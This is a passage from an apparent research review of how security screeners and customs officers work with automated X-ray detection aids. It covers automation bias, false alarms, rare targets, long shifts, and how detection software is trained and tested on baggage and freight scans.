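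Goh then took the aid away for a second session. People who had used it in the first session did better than people who had never had one, and those who had used the more reliable circle did best. Eye movement records showed that the circle had led them to look longer at the target, which may have taught them to recognise it. This is evidence against the common worry that an aid immediately erodes its users' skill. However, the experiment lasted only two sessions, and the result may not hold for an officer who has worked with an aid for years.

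### Threats that the aid does not mark

The 2025 experiment is also fairly encouraging about how screeners perform when an aid misses a bomb. The aid alone would have found 75% of the bombs. The screeners who worked with it found 90% to 93%, depending on the group. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the aid missed.

Screeners also accepted many more correct alarms than wrong ones. Huegli and colleagues see this as evidence against complacency, because it suggests that screeners were examining each alarm for themselves. They add that nobody could become complacent with an aid that was right in only 48 of its 80 alarms.

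That argument is about alarms, but at a port, complacency matters most for loads that don't trigger one. The screeners in this experiment had unusually good reasons to keep looking. Their aid ignored guns and knives, so between 11% and 18% of the unmarked images contained a threat, depending on the group. At the port in the previous section, only about 1 in 9,500 unflagged loads contained contraband. The experiment is good evidence that trained people can search properly alongside an aid when they keep finding things, but it is a weak test of whether they would still do so after months of finding nothing.

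### Correct alarms that screeners ignore

When most alarms turn out to be wrong, people begin to dismiss them, including the correct ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Hügli and colleagues measured it in 2020, in an experiment with 122 airport screeners and three versions of an explosives aid. (Hügli is the Huegli of the 2025 experiment; his name appears in both spellings.) The first version resembled airport equipment of the time. The second raised fewer false alarms but also found fewer threats. The third represented a policy of switching the aid on for only a quarter of bags. Hügli gives the results in CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the centre's newsletter:

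| Version of the aid | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that were correct | Alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like equipment in service | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners accepted alarms about as often as the alarms were correct. The first and third versions of the aid differed greatly in how many threats they found, but their alarms were equally likely to be correct, and screeners accepted those alarms at nearly the same rate.

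If 30% of alarms are correct and a missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary search, the best response is to search every flagged bag. A screener who instead matched acceptance to accuracy, accepting 30% of the alarms at random, would catch only 30% of the threats that the aid had found.

The screeners did better than that because they could partly tell correct alarms from wrong ones. But the first version led them to ignore about half of the correct alarms on difficult targets, so they and the aid together found fewer of these targets than the aid would have found alone. They depended on the aid much less for bombs, which they had learned to recognise. They found between 79% and 88% of the bombs with every version, including the one that marked only 21% of them.

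Dismissing alarms also had a benefit. The first version of the aid raised four times as many false alarms as the others, but screeners rejected most of them and sent about the same share of harmless bags for search in all three conditions. An airport that had to search 20% of its bags would soon have long queues, so employers often want screeners to keep traffic moving. The screeners did so, but they also dismissed some of the aid's correct alarms.

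The experiment also shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of an aid. Judging by the figures in the table, about 9% of the images contained something the aid should have marked. At that rate, the third version is right about 88% of the time and the first about 80%, even though the third misses nearly four threats in five. Hügli and colleagues recommend judging an aid by its sensitivity and positive predictive value instead.

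At the invented port, only 1.8% of alarms were correct. The experiment did not test rates near that low, and screeners who accepted 30% of alarms when 30% were correct would not necessarily accept 2% when 2% were correct. The results do suggest that screeners would accept fewer alarms if fewer were correct.

Many researchers have concluded from findings like these that false alarms discourage people from using an aid more than misses do. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tested this with a simulated baggage task. Participants worked without an aid, with one that tended to miss threats, or with one that tended to raise false alarms. A points system encouraged some of them to report threats freely and others to be cautious. People with the miss-prone aid reported actual threats faster, but otherwise neither speed nor accuracy generally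 differed between the two aids. An agency therefore could not assume that its officers would make better use of software adjusted to raise fewer alarms.

### How far people fall short of the ideal

The previous section used Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley's finding that people with an aid performed about as well as if they had deferred to it half the time. In their study, *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, participants looked for a knife in colour images of baggage, with and without an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid only displayed a written verdict that the knife was present or absent. It marked nothing in the image, so miscues cannot explain the result.

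A hypothetical example shows how much following an aid inconsistently can reduce accuracy. Suppose half the images contain a knife and a person working alone is right about 80% of the time. Someone who always followed the aid would be right 93% of the time, and someone who weighed the aid's verdict perfectly against the image would be right about 94% of the time. Someone who followed the aid in a random half of cases and used their own judgment in the rest would be right 86.5% of the time. That person would do better by looking at the image less, which is a problem for the view that human review is a safeguard.

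The researchers ran the task three times, varying whether the aid's verdict came before or after the image, how certain people could be about what the target looked like, and how often the target appeared. None of these changes made much difference. People also used the aid much less efficiently than in earlier experiments with simple abstract signals, so results from simpler laboratory tasks probably overstate how well people work with aids.

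This comparison assumes that the aid is better than the person. If officers recognise a type of contraband more reliably than their software does, following the software more often would make them worse at finding it. If screeners in the 2020 experiment had always followed the third version of the aid, they would have found about a quarter as many bombs as they did.

### Expertise, trust and explanations

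Agencies could solve poor use of an aid with training if inexperience were the only cause. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students. Half of the images contained a gun or a knife. Half of each group had an aid and could set it to mark the exact location of a suspected threat, mark the whole image or stay off. The aid was correct 75% of the time. It never missed a threat, so every error was a false alarm or a miscue.

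With the aid, the students' average sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.15 to 1.49, and the share of threats they correctly located rose from 42% to 57%. The screeners' sensitivity hardly changed, at 2.29 without the aid and 2.33 with it. They were far better than the students with or without help. The difference between the groups' gains was just short of statistical significance for sensitivity but clear for locating threats.

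Calculated from the screeners' average scores, the hit rate rose from roughly 76% without the aid to 84% with it, and the false alarm rate rose from about 6% to 9%. The screeners became more willing to flag a bag but no better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. A manager who saw only the increase in hits might give the aid too much credit, since the screeners could have achieved much the same result by lowering their own threshold for flagging a bag.

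Screeners accepted 76% of the alarms and students 58%. When the aid indicated that a bag was safe, screeners agreed 96% of the time and students 88%. Chavaillaz and colleagues conclude that experts judge an aid's reliability more accurately and use the aid to confirm what they already think. Another explanation is that experts agree with correct advice more often because they can see the threat for themselves. High agreement alone therefore does not show that the aid influenced anyone. The aid never missed a threat, so the experiment could not show whether experts would have caught its misses.

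Both groups rated the aid as about equally trustworthy, and the screeners' ratings were unrelated to how often they followed its advice. The other experiments showed similar gaps between people's opinions of an aid and their use of it. If an agency used a questionnaire to find out whether its officers trust their software too much, officers who rarely check the software's results could still give reassuring answers.

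In a second experiment, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether explaining an aid's weak points helps (*Some cues are more equal than others*). They gave 120 psychology students 256 greyscale images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. The aid was right either 72% or 91% of the time. For some students, its false alarms marked objects that resembled a weapon, and for others, objects that could hardly be mistaken for one. Half of the students also read a short explanation of why the aid might confuse a harmless object with a threat.

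The explanation did not improve detection. Students who had read it took 1.59 seconds to report a threat, compared with 1.37 seconds for those who had not. With the less reliable aid, they also took about a second longer to clear a harmless bag. Such delays would add up at a busy border post. The explanation was brief and included no examples or practice, and Chavaillaz and colleagues think longer, interactive training is still worth testing.

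The kind of false alarm mattered more. Sensitivity was 2.57 when the wrongly marked objects were implausible and 2.14 when they were plausible. Students also accepted more alarms when the marked objects looked like weapons. This is a problem for developers because better software tends to make more plausible mistakes. As it stops marking obviously harmless objects, its remaining errors become harder for people to catch, and the human check adds less. The students still did better overall with the 91% aid than with the 72% one.

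The students also underestimated the aid's reliability, by about 10 percentage points when it was less reliable and by 20 when it was more reliable. People may notice a good aid's errors more because they are unusual. If officers do the same, their trust in the software may not rise to match improvements in its accuracy.

### Alarms with degrees of certainty

Most of these aids either raised an alarm or did not. Some freight software gives more information. DIRVA's percentage scores, for example, should help analysts distinguish strong alarms from doubtful ones.

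*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared two versions of an automated aid for subway security in China. One displayed only "Danger" or "Safe". The other added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain results. Eighteen graduate students each saw 100 images with each version, and 30% of the images contained a forbidden item. The aid was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, with six students at each level.

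Students using the two-message version did better as the aid became more reliable. With the four-message version, their sensitivity was highest at 80% reliability and fell to 1.87 at 90%, well below the 2.56 the aid would have achieved alone. Zhou suggests that graded messages help people when an aid is often wrong and they need to think about its advice, but confuse them when they could simply follow it.

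This is weak evidence for deciding how freight software should present its results. The important comparison involved six students. At 90% reliability, only 16 in 100 images carried one of the two intermediate messages, a small number to have caused such a large drop. Zhou also excluded one participant for doing worse than the aid, although such an experiment should be able to detect that outcome. A percentage score like DIRVA's has many more than four levels, and analysts use it to decide the order of their work as well as to judge single images.

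The students also tried an alarm-only version, which hid every image the aid classified as safe. Zhou asked how they felt about this version but did not compare their detection performance with that in the other versions. At 70% reliability, students found it unacceptable, with good reason, since the hidden images contained 9 of every 30 forbidden items. At 90% reliability, it received the highest ratings of all three versions, although the hidden images still contained 3 of every 30 forbidden items, which the students could not have found.

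### Why one aid can cause both distrust and overreliance

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, found that the same screeners trusted the same aid both too much and too little. They analysed the results of 98 professional screeners, who each judged 384 images and had up to 15 seconds per image. One group saw relatively easy images without an aid, another saw easy images with one, and the third saw harder images with one. Sixteen images in each set contained a bomb. The aid marked 12 of these and raised false alarms on 9% of the images without a bomb.

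On the easier images, screeners ignored 42% of the correct alarms and missed 60% of the bombs that the aid had not marked. On the harder images, they ignored 54% and missed 82%. The aid still helped screeners find more bombs in the easier images, but with nearly twice as many false alarms. They would have found even more bombs by accepting every alarm.

The aid in this experiment had almost the same error rates as the one in 2025, yet the results were very different:

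| | 2025 experiment | 2022, easier images | 2022, harder images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs that the aid marked | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Alarms that were correct | 60% | 26% | 26% |
| Unmarked images that contained a bomb | 1 in 28 | 1 in 85 | 1 in 85 |
| Unmarked bombs that screeners found | at least 60% | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs that screeners found | 90–93% | about half | about 40% |

The same arithmetic as at the invented port explains part of this. In the 2022 study, about three alarms in four were wrong, but nearly 99% of the unmarked images contained no bomb, so screeners had reason both to doubt the alarms and to feel safe without one. Huegli and colleagues describe trusting unmarked images as rational, but both habits lead screeners to miss bombs.

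The difficulty of the images explains more. Screeners who can recognise a bomb can confirm the aid's correct alarms and notice what it has missed. Otherwise they can go only by the aid's record, which gives them reason to dismiss its alarms and to trust it when it raises none. Both faults grew as the images became harder. In the 2025 experiment, trained screeners could easily recognise the bombs, and neither fault reduced their detection much.

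However, the figures for unmarked bombs probably overstate overreliance. The experiment counted screeners as relying on the aid whenever they missed an unmarked bomb, even if they would have missed it without the aid. They also missed 42% and 54% of the bombs that the aid did mark, which shows that many of these bombs were hard to see. Separating overreliance from difficulty would require a group that judged the same images unaided, and the experiment had no such group for the harder images. Each screener also saw only four unmarked bombs, so one or two unusual images could have changed the result considerably.

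A general instruction to trust the software more, or to trust it less, is likely to cause problems. Telling officers to trust it more might lead them to accept more correct alarms but check unflagged loads less carefully. Telling them to trust it less might make them more careful with unflagged loads but more likely to dismiss correct alarms. Officers need separate guidance on what an alarm means and what the absence of one means, because the same software can be much more reliable in one case than in the other.

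### From bags to containers

No known experiment has tested freight officers reading scans with an automated aid. The argument that automation bias affects them is based on experiments with baggage screening, research in other fields such as medicine, and the similarity of the work.

The closest study is on air cargo, and its participants had no automated aid. In 2020, CASRA and the International Air Transport Association tested more than 100 people from several continents online. Participants saw 160 cargo images, half of which contained a bomb, for 15 seconds each. Some then trained with CASRA's software for an average of 11 hours. On a second test, training had raised hits by 8% and reduced false alarms by 6% on average. CASRA designed the study to illustrate the benefits of such training, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

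Before the cargo test, participants in the study looked for guns and knives in black-and-white images of bags. Their performance on the two tests was strongly correlated. Reading the two kinds of image therefore seems to require some of the same visual ability, which makes it more reasonable to expect similar mistakes with bags and cargo.

Freight officers, unlike baggage screeners, also compare the image with a declaration. CASRA included a short exercise in which participants checked cargo images against air waybills, the documents that describe an air shipment. More experienced screeners did not do significantly better, but CASRA thinks the waybills may have been too simple to reveal a difference. Baggage experiments have no comparable task. A declaration that lists machinery can help an officer recognise a false alarm over a machine part, but it can also give the officer a convenient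 reason to dismiss a correct alarm.

The effect of miscues is the finding most likely to carry over to freight, since it has appeared among students, professional screeners and radiologists, who were looking at quite different things. How large it would be in freight is hard to guess. A wagon has many more places to search than a bag, so an officer who stops after checking one box on the image may leave more of it unexamined. But in a wagon full of identical goods, a foreign object may be conspicuous enough for the officer to notice anyway.

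Distrust of alarms probably carries over to freight too, and the pressure to dismiss them is greater there. An officer who flags a harmless container may cause hours of unloading and then have to explain the delay, whereas a participant in an experiment flags a harmless bag with a click and never sees any consequences. Correct alarms are also rarer at a port than in any of these experiments, and separate research examines the effects of rarity.

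The screeners in the 2022 and 2025 experiments knew the aid's hit and false alarm rates and practised on more than 50 images, with feedback after each. Port officers, by contrast, get feedback only on the loads that inspectors open, so they have almost no chance to discover that the aid can fail to raise an alarm when it should.

The kind of contraband matters for a similar reason. Trained screeners in the 2025 experiment recognised bombs because they had learned what the components look like. Undeclared goods have no standard appearance, and a customs officer may be looking for cigarettes in one load and people in the next. Customs officers may therefore perform more like the group given harder images, who ignored more of the aid's correct alarms and missed more of the threats it had not marked.

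Under DIRVA's kind of ranking, the most likely problem seems to be that analysts run out of time before they reach the low-ranked wagons, and the baggage experiments provide the least evidence about this. Except in Zhou's version with hidden images, participants in every experiment here saw one image after another and were asked to judge each, so they could not spend two minutes on a suspicious bag and then skip the next ten. An experiment on ranking would have to give analysts a whole train of scans and a single deadline, hide some contraband near the bottom of the list, and record which images they opened.

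## Studies of rare threats, long shifts and time limits

In most of the experiments with aids, between 4% and 50% of the images contained a threat. Contraband in freight is probably much rarer, and rarity alone makes people miss a larger share of what they are looking for, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This matters for overreliance because software that sorts loads also changes how often the images an officer reads contain a threat.

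### Why people miss rare targets

Radiologists raised the concern first. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues studied it in 2005 in general experiments on visual search, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Participants in these experiments look for a target that appears in about half of the images or in only a few. Making targets rare can raise the share of targets that people miss from 10% to between 30% and 40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

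Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that rarity mainly shifts the decision criterion, making people more willing to answer that nothing is there. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, so the typical person looking for rare targets was more inclined to give that answer than roughly 96% of people looking for common ones. Sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was about as large in professionals as in novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

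Suppose the officer at the invented port became more cautious and flagged only 1% of harmless loads instead of 5%. Based on how hit rates and false alarm rates move together among professional screeners, the officer's hit rate would fall from 80% to between 65% and 70%. The port's records would show about 400 fewer needless examinations among 10,000 loads. The port would also miss one or two more of its ten contraband loads, but those misses would not appear in the records.

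A screener who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should become more reluctant to report a threat as threats get rarer. This shift is harmful only when a miss is much worse than a needless search, as it is with explosives.

Eye movement records show that people miss rare targets in two ways. Donnelly and colleagues report that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, so they may give up before they reach the target. People are also slower to recognise a rare target when they are looking straight at it, and more likely to reject it.

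### Trained officers and professional screeners

Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the effect in the laboratory. For example, they had people search in pairs, made them answer more slowly, and added common targets to the rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people found more of the rare targets only when the researchers interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. The bursts also led to more false alarms.

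Wolfe and colleagues then tested newly trained American checkpoint officers, in a study that Hopkin describes in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The officers looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of bags. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The officers found threats better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, so their training had not removed the effect of rarity. The fourth set came after three others and included feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

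Experienced screeners show the effect too. In an experiment published by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger in 2020, 71 professional screeners each completed two one-hour sessions. Half of the images contained a threat in one session and one in eight in the other. When threats were rarer, the screeners found a smaller share of them, raised fewer false alarms and cleared harmless bags faster. The experiment also forms part of Buser's *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023).

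The screeners knew the threat rate before they started, but their caution kept changing over the first 40 minutes as they experienced that rate. Telling officers how rare contraband is, or warning them about the effect, may therefore do little. One image in eight is a high threat rate for freight, so the experiment shows that professionals are affected, but not how strongly they would respond at a port.

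Few laboratory studies use target rates below 1%, because participants would have to judge hundreds of images to see a handful of targets. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* avoided this problem by analysing millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect simulated baggage. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that players found 92% of targets whose type appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of targets from 30 very rare types.

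Half of the searches in the game contained a target, so the players found things often, but they still missed the kinds they seldom saw. This weakens a reassuring argument about airports from Donnelly and colleagues, who point out that screeners also look for less dangerous prohibited items and so find something more often than many experiments assume. A customs officer who regularly finds cigarettes is in a similar position, and the game suggests that those finds would not keep the officer good at spotting something that turns up once in several years. But the players were not professionals, and they had the least practice with the rarest items, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap.

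### What officers learn from feedback

Laboratory studies may also exaggerate the effect by giving people feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that a harmless image was harmless, which strengthens the expectation of finding nothing. In recent experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, people became less willing to report rare targets only when they received feedback. Port officers rarely find out whether a load they cleared was harmless, so the effect on them may be smaller than in the laboratory.

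Most of the feedback that officers do receive, however, concerns false alarms. In a simulated breast screening task, researchers gave feedback that exaggerated participants' misses, and participants became so ready to report a cancer that the usual effect reversed. Hearing mostly about false alarms would presumably make officers more hesitant to report a threat, but this is an inference from the breast screening result.

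### Long sessions and heavy workloads

European rules allow airport screeners to read X-ray images of passenger baggage for 20 minutes at a time, after which they take a ten-minute break or move to another task. According to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), the limit probably comes from research on vigilance, in which people watch for a single simple signal and often begin to miss it after about 15 minutes.

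Reading scans differs from the task in vigilance experiments, where someone watching a display can miss a signal by looking away for a moment. A screener has to decide about every image. People in vigilance experiments typically find fewer signals, raise more false alarms and slow down over time. In a four-hour laboratory test that Buser describes, professional screeners also found fewer threats after the first hour, but they raised fewer false alarms and worked faster. Rare targets produce the same combination. One explanation, called dynamic-allocation resource theory, is that people save effort by searching faster and flagging less.

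Buser's own experiment found no decline in sensitivity over an hour. Screeners who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes did no better than those who worked straight through, but those without breaks reported more distress.

Workload seems to matter more than session length. At an Australian airport, hit rates fell during sessions of up to 30 minutes only when screeners read more than 5.4 images a minute. Buser's thesis reports a decline of about two percentage points, but the 2023 paper reports a fall from 94% to 87%.

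Buser and colleagues followed this up with a four-month study at an international airport. They let 22 screeners read cabin baggage images for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a room away from the checkpoint, and together they read more than 436,000 images. The airport's system inserted stored images of threats into the scans so the researchers could count misses. On average, the screeners who worked for up to an hour found 85.5% of these threats, and those who kept to about 20 minutes found 85.7%.

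Within the group that worked longer, the pace of work made a difference. Calculated from the study's published coefficients, an average screener's hit rate was about 87% early in a session, whatever the pace. The later figures were:

| Pace of work | Hit rate early in a session | Hit rate late in a session |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 81% |

The decline in detection was clear only at a high pace, where the share of threats missed rose from about 13% to 19%. The screeners also became faster and sent fewer bags for search. This suggests they had become less willing to flag bags, although the study could not measure false alarms directly.

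Only 15% of the images came at a high pace, so preventing such periods would have raised the airport's overall hit rate only slightly. Differences between individual screeners explained over five times as much of the variation as session length, pace, date and time of day together. Choosing and training screeners well might therefore achieve more than adjusting their shifts. The screeners could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the results are weak evidence about people who have to continue for a full hour. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

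High-pace periods may be more common in freight, since a single train can produce 60 images at once. But the Australian threshold of 5.4 images a minute does not apply to freight, because a wagon takes far more searching than a bag, so even two wagons a minute may be a fast pace.

### Time limits at airports and in freight

Airports also limit how long a screener may look at one image. The limit was 12 seconds at the airport in Buser's experiment and 20 seconds in the four-month study. Several of the experiments with aids allowed 15 seconds.

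These limits seldom determine how long screeners look. In the four-month study, the average decision took less than four of the 20 seconds allowed. Screeners mostly stop when they think they have seen enough, and they stop sooner when threats are rare or the pace is high. A longer limit might therefore change little. Making people wait before they answer did not help them find more rare targets in the experiments by Wolfe's group, but Caruso and colleagues cite another study in which it reduced the shift towards caution.

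The 20-minute rule applies to passenger baggage at European airports, so it doesn't cover customs analysts reading scans of trains. In the Lithuanian case, the practical limit is the half hour available for each train. An analyst who reads a whole train alone may work ten minutes longer than the airport rule allows, though still within the range that Buser and colleagues consider feasible for bags. If a second train follows immediately, the analyst reads for an hour. Neither the airport studies nor the experiments with aids tested a single deadline shared by a whole batch of images.

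### How an aid could help or harm

An aid divides loads into two groups with very different threat rates. At the invented port, 1 in 57 flagged loads contains a threat, compared with about 1 in 9,500 unflagged loads. If officers respond to these rates as people do in the laboratory, they will be more willing to report contraband in flagged loads and less willing to report it in unflagged ones.

The benefit for flagged loads could be small. One in 57 is just under 2%, about the rate many experiments use for rare targets. An officer who reads only flagged loads would still be looking for something rare and might still cancel correct alarms.

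An officer who read 200 images a shift would encounter contraband among unflagged loads about once in 47 shifts. After thousands of apparently correct "clear" verdicts, the officer would have had almost no practice at finding what the software misses. Players of the smartphone game did badly at finding targets they hardly ever saw, but they had no aid. The screeners who did have one encountered unmarked bombs far more often than this officer would encounter contraband. Applying either result to a port is therefore an extrapolation.

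Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley found that the frequency of targets made little difference to how well people used an aid. This is some evidence against a strong effect, but it comes from short laboratory sessions.

An aid that marks a location could help with one of the two failures seen in the eye movement records. It could lead officers to an object they would otherwise not have looked at, but they would still have to recognise it.

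Software can also save time, for example by matching wagons to their declarations. Hit rates at the airports fell only when the pace was high, so this could prevent some misses if officers can spend the saved time on the images. If the agency instead uses that time to scan more traffic with the same staff, the pace stays high. Buser and colleagues note that people also tend to rely more on automation when they are busy, citing experiments including one on controlling unmanned aircraft. A freight officer would then be most likely to assume that no alarm means no threat during the busiest hours, when a tired officer is also most likely to miss the threat unaided.

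## Tests of the detection software

The harm from overreliance depends on how often the software is wrong and which loads it is wrong about. Unlike the aids in the experiments, real software has unknown error rates that testers have to measure, and the results depend heavily on the test images they choose.

### How a model learns to find objects

Most of this software is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on scans in which people have drawn a box around each object of interest and labelled it, for example as a knife. The network produces its own boxes and labels, and the training program measures how far they differ from the human ones and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the network can mark objects in new scans and give each mark a confidence score. The supplier or the agency decides how high a score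 must be to raise an alarm.

The network learns any pattern that separates the labelled objects from the rest of the training images. These patterns can come from the object itself, such as the outline of a blade, but also from the scanner that made the images or the way people packed the bags. The software therefore works best on objects, loads and scanners like those in its training images.

Labelled scans take a long time to produce. For *STING-BEE* (2025), Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues spent about 3,109 hours packing, scanning and labelling bags to produce 46,642 images, or about four minutes per image. Repacking a freight container would take longer. Suppliers of airport software told CASRA they needed hundreds if not thousands of images for each type of item (*Report on Commercial AI Systems*, 2023).

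Developers can avoid much of this work by making synthetic scans, in which they insert the image of a threat into a scan of a harmless bag. To look realistic, the combined image has to match how X-rays pass through overlapping objects. The share of rays that passes through an object is e^(−φ), where φ, the optical depth, increases with the object's thickness and with how strongly its material absorbs the rays. Where two objects overlap, their optical depths add, so the shares multiply. If one object lets 50% of the rays through and another 40%, only 20% get through both. Averaging the two images would give 45%, making the overlap look lighter than the denser object alone.

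Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *OneFocus*, used this rule to make 3,000 synthetic scans with heavy overlap, about 6% of their collection of baggage and parcel images. Their model, which answers questions about a scan in words, got 64.7% of multiple-choice questions right when trained without the synthetic scans and 72.8% when trained with them. But synthetic scans only put known objects into new surroundings, so somebody still has to obtain and scan each object first.

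### Materials, shapes and anomalies

Explosives detection systems at airports identify explosives mainly by their material. They estimate properties such as density from X-ray measurements and raise an alarm when these match an explosive, whatever its shape. Software for finding guns and knives, which the aviation industry calls an automated prohibited items detection system, relies on shape, so it can make mistakes that a material-based system would not. For example, according to CASRA, it can mistake long, pointed metal supports in a bag for knives.

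Anomaly detection needs no examples of contraband, which suits customs work, where contraband is varied and examples are few. It compares a load with what is normal for loads of that kind, or with what the trader declared, and flags the difference. One example is the Indian model that checks whether a cargo is as uniform as its declaration suggests. The drawback is that plenty of legitimate cargo is also unusual.

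Nearly all public tests are of shape-based detection software. They are informative about software that looks for weapons in parcels, but much less so about software like DIRVA, which looks for anomalies.

### How researchers score a detector

*Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison, covering ten detectors and six public collections of baggage scans. Its main measure is mean average precision. A detector's box around an object counts as correct if it has the right label and the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the threshold for an alarm usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision is the mean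 precision over all levels of recall. Mean average precision is the average of this figure over the types of object, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

This score summarizes the detector's performance across all possible thresholds, but an officer uses the detector at only one. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that the software finds 80% of threats.

Cani and colleagues' test also provides little evidence about false alarms at a port, because its images include so few harmless loads. Four of its six image collections contain no threat-free scans, according to a count by Velayudhan and colleagues, whose own collection has 949, about 2% of the total. For half of the alarms at the invented port to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%, but a detector that raised no false alarms on those 949 scans could still have a rate of about 0.3%.

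Cani and colleagues found no type of network that was best everywhere, and no clear link between the size of a collection and the scores on it. They also added three modules designed for X-ray images to a modern general-purpose detector, and were surprised that each made it worse. Its average score fell from 0.80 to about 0.73. Earlier researchers had reported gains from these modules with older detectors. A customs service therefore can't assume that a promising technique will improve the software it already has.

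The detectors were fast enough. The slowest took 187 milliseconds per image on an ordinary graphics card, whereas a Lithuanian analyst has 30 seconds for each wagon.

### Unfamiliar scanners

Two scanners can produce different colours and textures from the same bag because their designs differ or because one is more worn. Researchers use EDS, one of the six collections, to test how this affects detection. It has 14,219 images from three scanners, showing ten kinds of everyday object, such as bottles, scissors and laptops. Researchers train a detector on images from one scanner and test it on images from another.

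Cani and colleagues' ten detectors had average scores between 0.42 and 0.65 in this test. On the other five collections, where training and test images came from the same source, scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.93. The collections contain different objects, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the change of scanner reduced accuracy. The detector that performed best with unfamiliar scanners was also the slowest.

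In *ALDI-ray*, Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025) tried to recover the lost accuracy using unlabelled images from the new scanner. Their method uses two copies of the network. The first marks objects in slightly altered images from the new scanner, and the second learns to produce the same marks on heavily altered versions of those images. The first copy is a running average of the second, so the two improve together. The network also continues to train on labelled images from the old scanner.

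An older detector trained only on the old scanner scored 40% on average. The score rose to 56% when the same type of network was used with the adaptation method, and to about 73% when the best of the newer networks was used with it. Heidari and colleagues did not report scores for the newer networks without adaptation, so part of the last gain may come from using a better network.

This is good news for ports, because a new scanner produces unlabelled images from its first day. But scores fell for some objects, which the averages don't show. In the comparison with the older type of network, the score for knives rose from 17% to 41%, while the score for umbrellas fell from 85% to 77%. An update that improves software overall can make it worse at finding one kind of object, and an agency would notice only if it tested each kind separately.

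Larger changes can reduce detection much more. Velayudhan and colleagues trained five models on their own scans and tested them on two other collections, using only threat types found in all the collections. The models correctly located between 1.3% and 8.7% of the threats. One of the weaker models had been designed to handle changes of scanner. Allowing much looser boxes around the threats raised the best result to only 21.5%. The scanners, packing and individual items all differed between collections, so the test can't show which change reduced detection most. At a port, however, all three may change together.

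Wen and colleagues found a much smaller loss. They trained a model, STING-BEE, separately on Velayudhan and colleagues' collection and on their own, which combines scans from airports, subway stations and parcel centres. They then tested both versions on scans from Velayudhan and colleagues' collection. The version trained on that collection scored 46.5% for locating objects, and the version trained on Wen and colleagues' scored 38.8%. Training on varied sources may explain the smaller loss, although the two studies tested transfer in opposite directions and with different measures. If variety does help, a customs service would gain more from collecting scans at all its border posts than from collecting many more at one.

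### Clutter and hidden objects

Two of the collections that Cani and colleagues used sort their test images by difficulty. The averages below are for all ten detectors.

| Test images | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Knives and scissors, little or no overlap | 0.88 | 0.79–0.93 |
| Knives and scissors, severe overlap | 0.85 | 0.77–0.92 |
| Mixed items, one in each image | 0.88 | 0.83–0.92 |
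| Mixed items, several in each image | 0.88 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Mixed items, deliberately hidden | 0.74 | 0.68–0.80 |

Ordinary clutter reduced the scores only slightly, but deliberate hiding reduced them by about 15 points. The hidden items may also have been harder to recognise for other reasons, such as their size. A supplier could report excellent results on cluttered bags without having tested whether the software detects deliberately hidden items, which is what a customs service most needs to know.

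Overlap also makes objects harder for people to find, so officers and software are likely to miss some of the same ones. But CASRA thinks software probably needs less contrast than people do to detect an item, so it may find some objects that they would miss.

### Threats missing from the training images

Even a test with hidden objects includes only the hiding methods that somebody thought of. Researchers led by Macquarie University in Australia trained software to find trafficked marine animals in 3D scans of airport luggage. Xinhua's *AI helps detect smuggled seahorses, shark fins in airport scans* (2026) reports that they made nearly 300 scans using specimens from real seizures, imitating how smugglers had packed them. The software detected 96% of seahorses, 95% of shark fins and 86% of sea cucumbers.

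The lead author, Vanessa Pirotta, said that the team could "only mock up" trafficking based on earlier detections. The 96% is therefore a detection rate for seahorses packed in ways that officers have already discovered. The test was also small. Even with 100 test scans of sea cucumbers, a result of 86% would be consistent with a true rate from about 78% to 92%. The researchers listed false alarms among the limitations, but Xinhua gives no rate for them.

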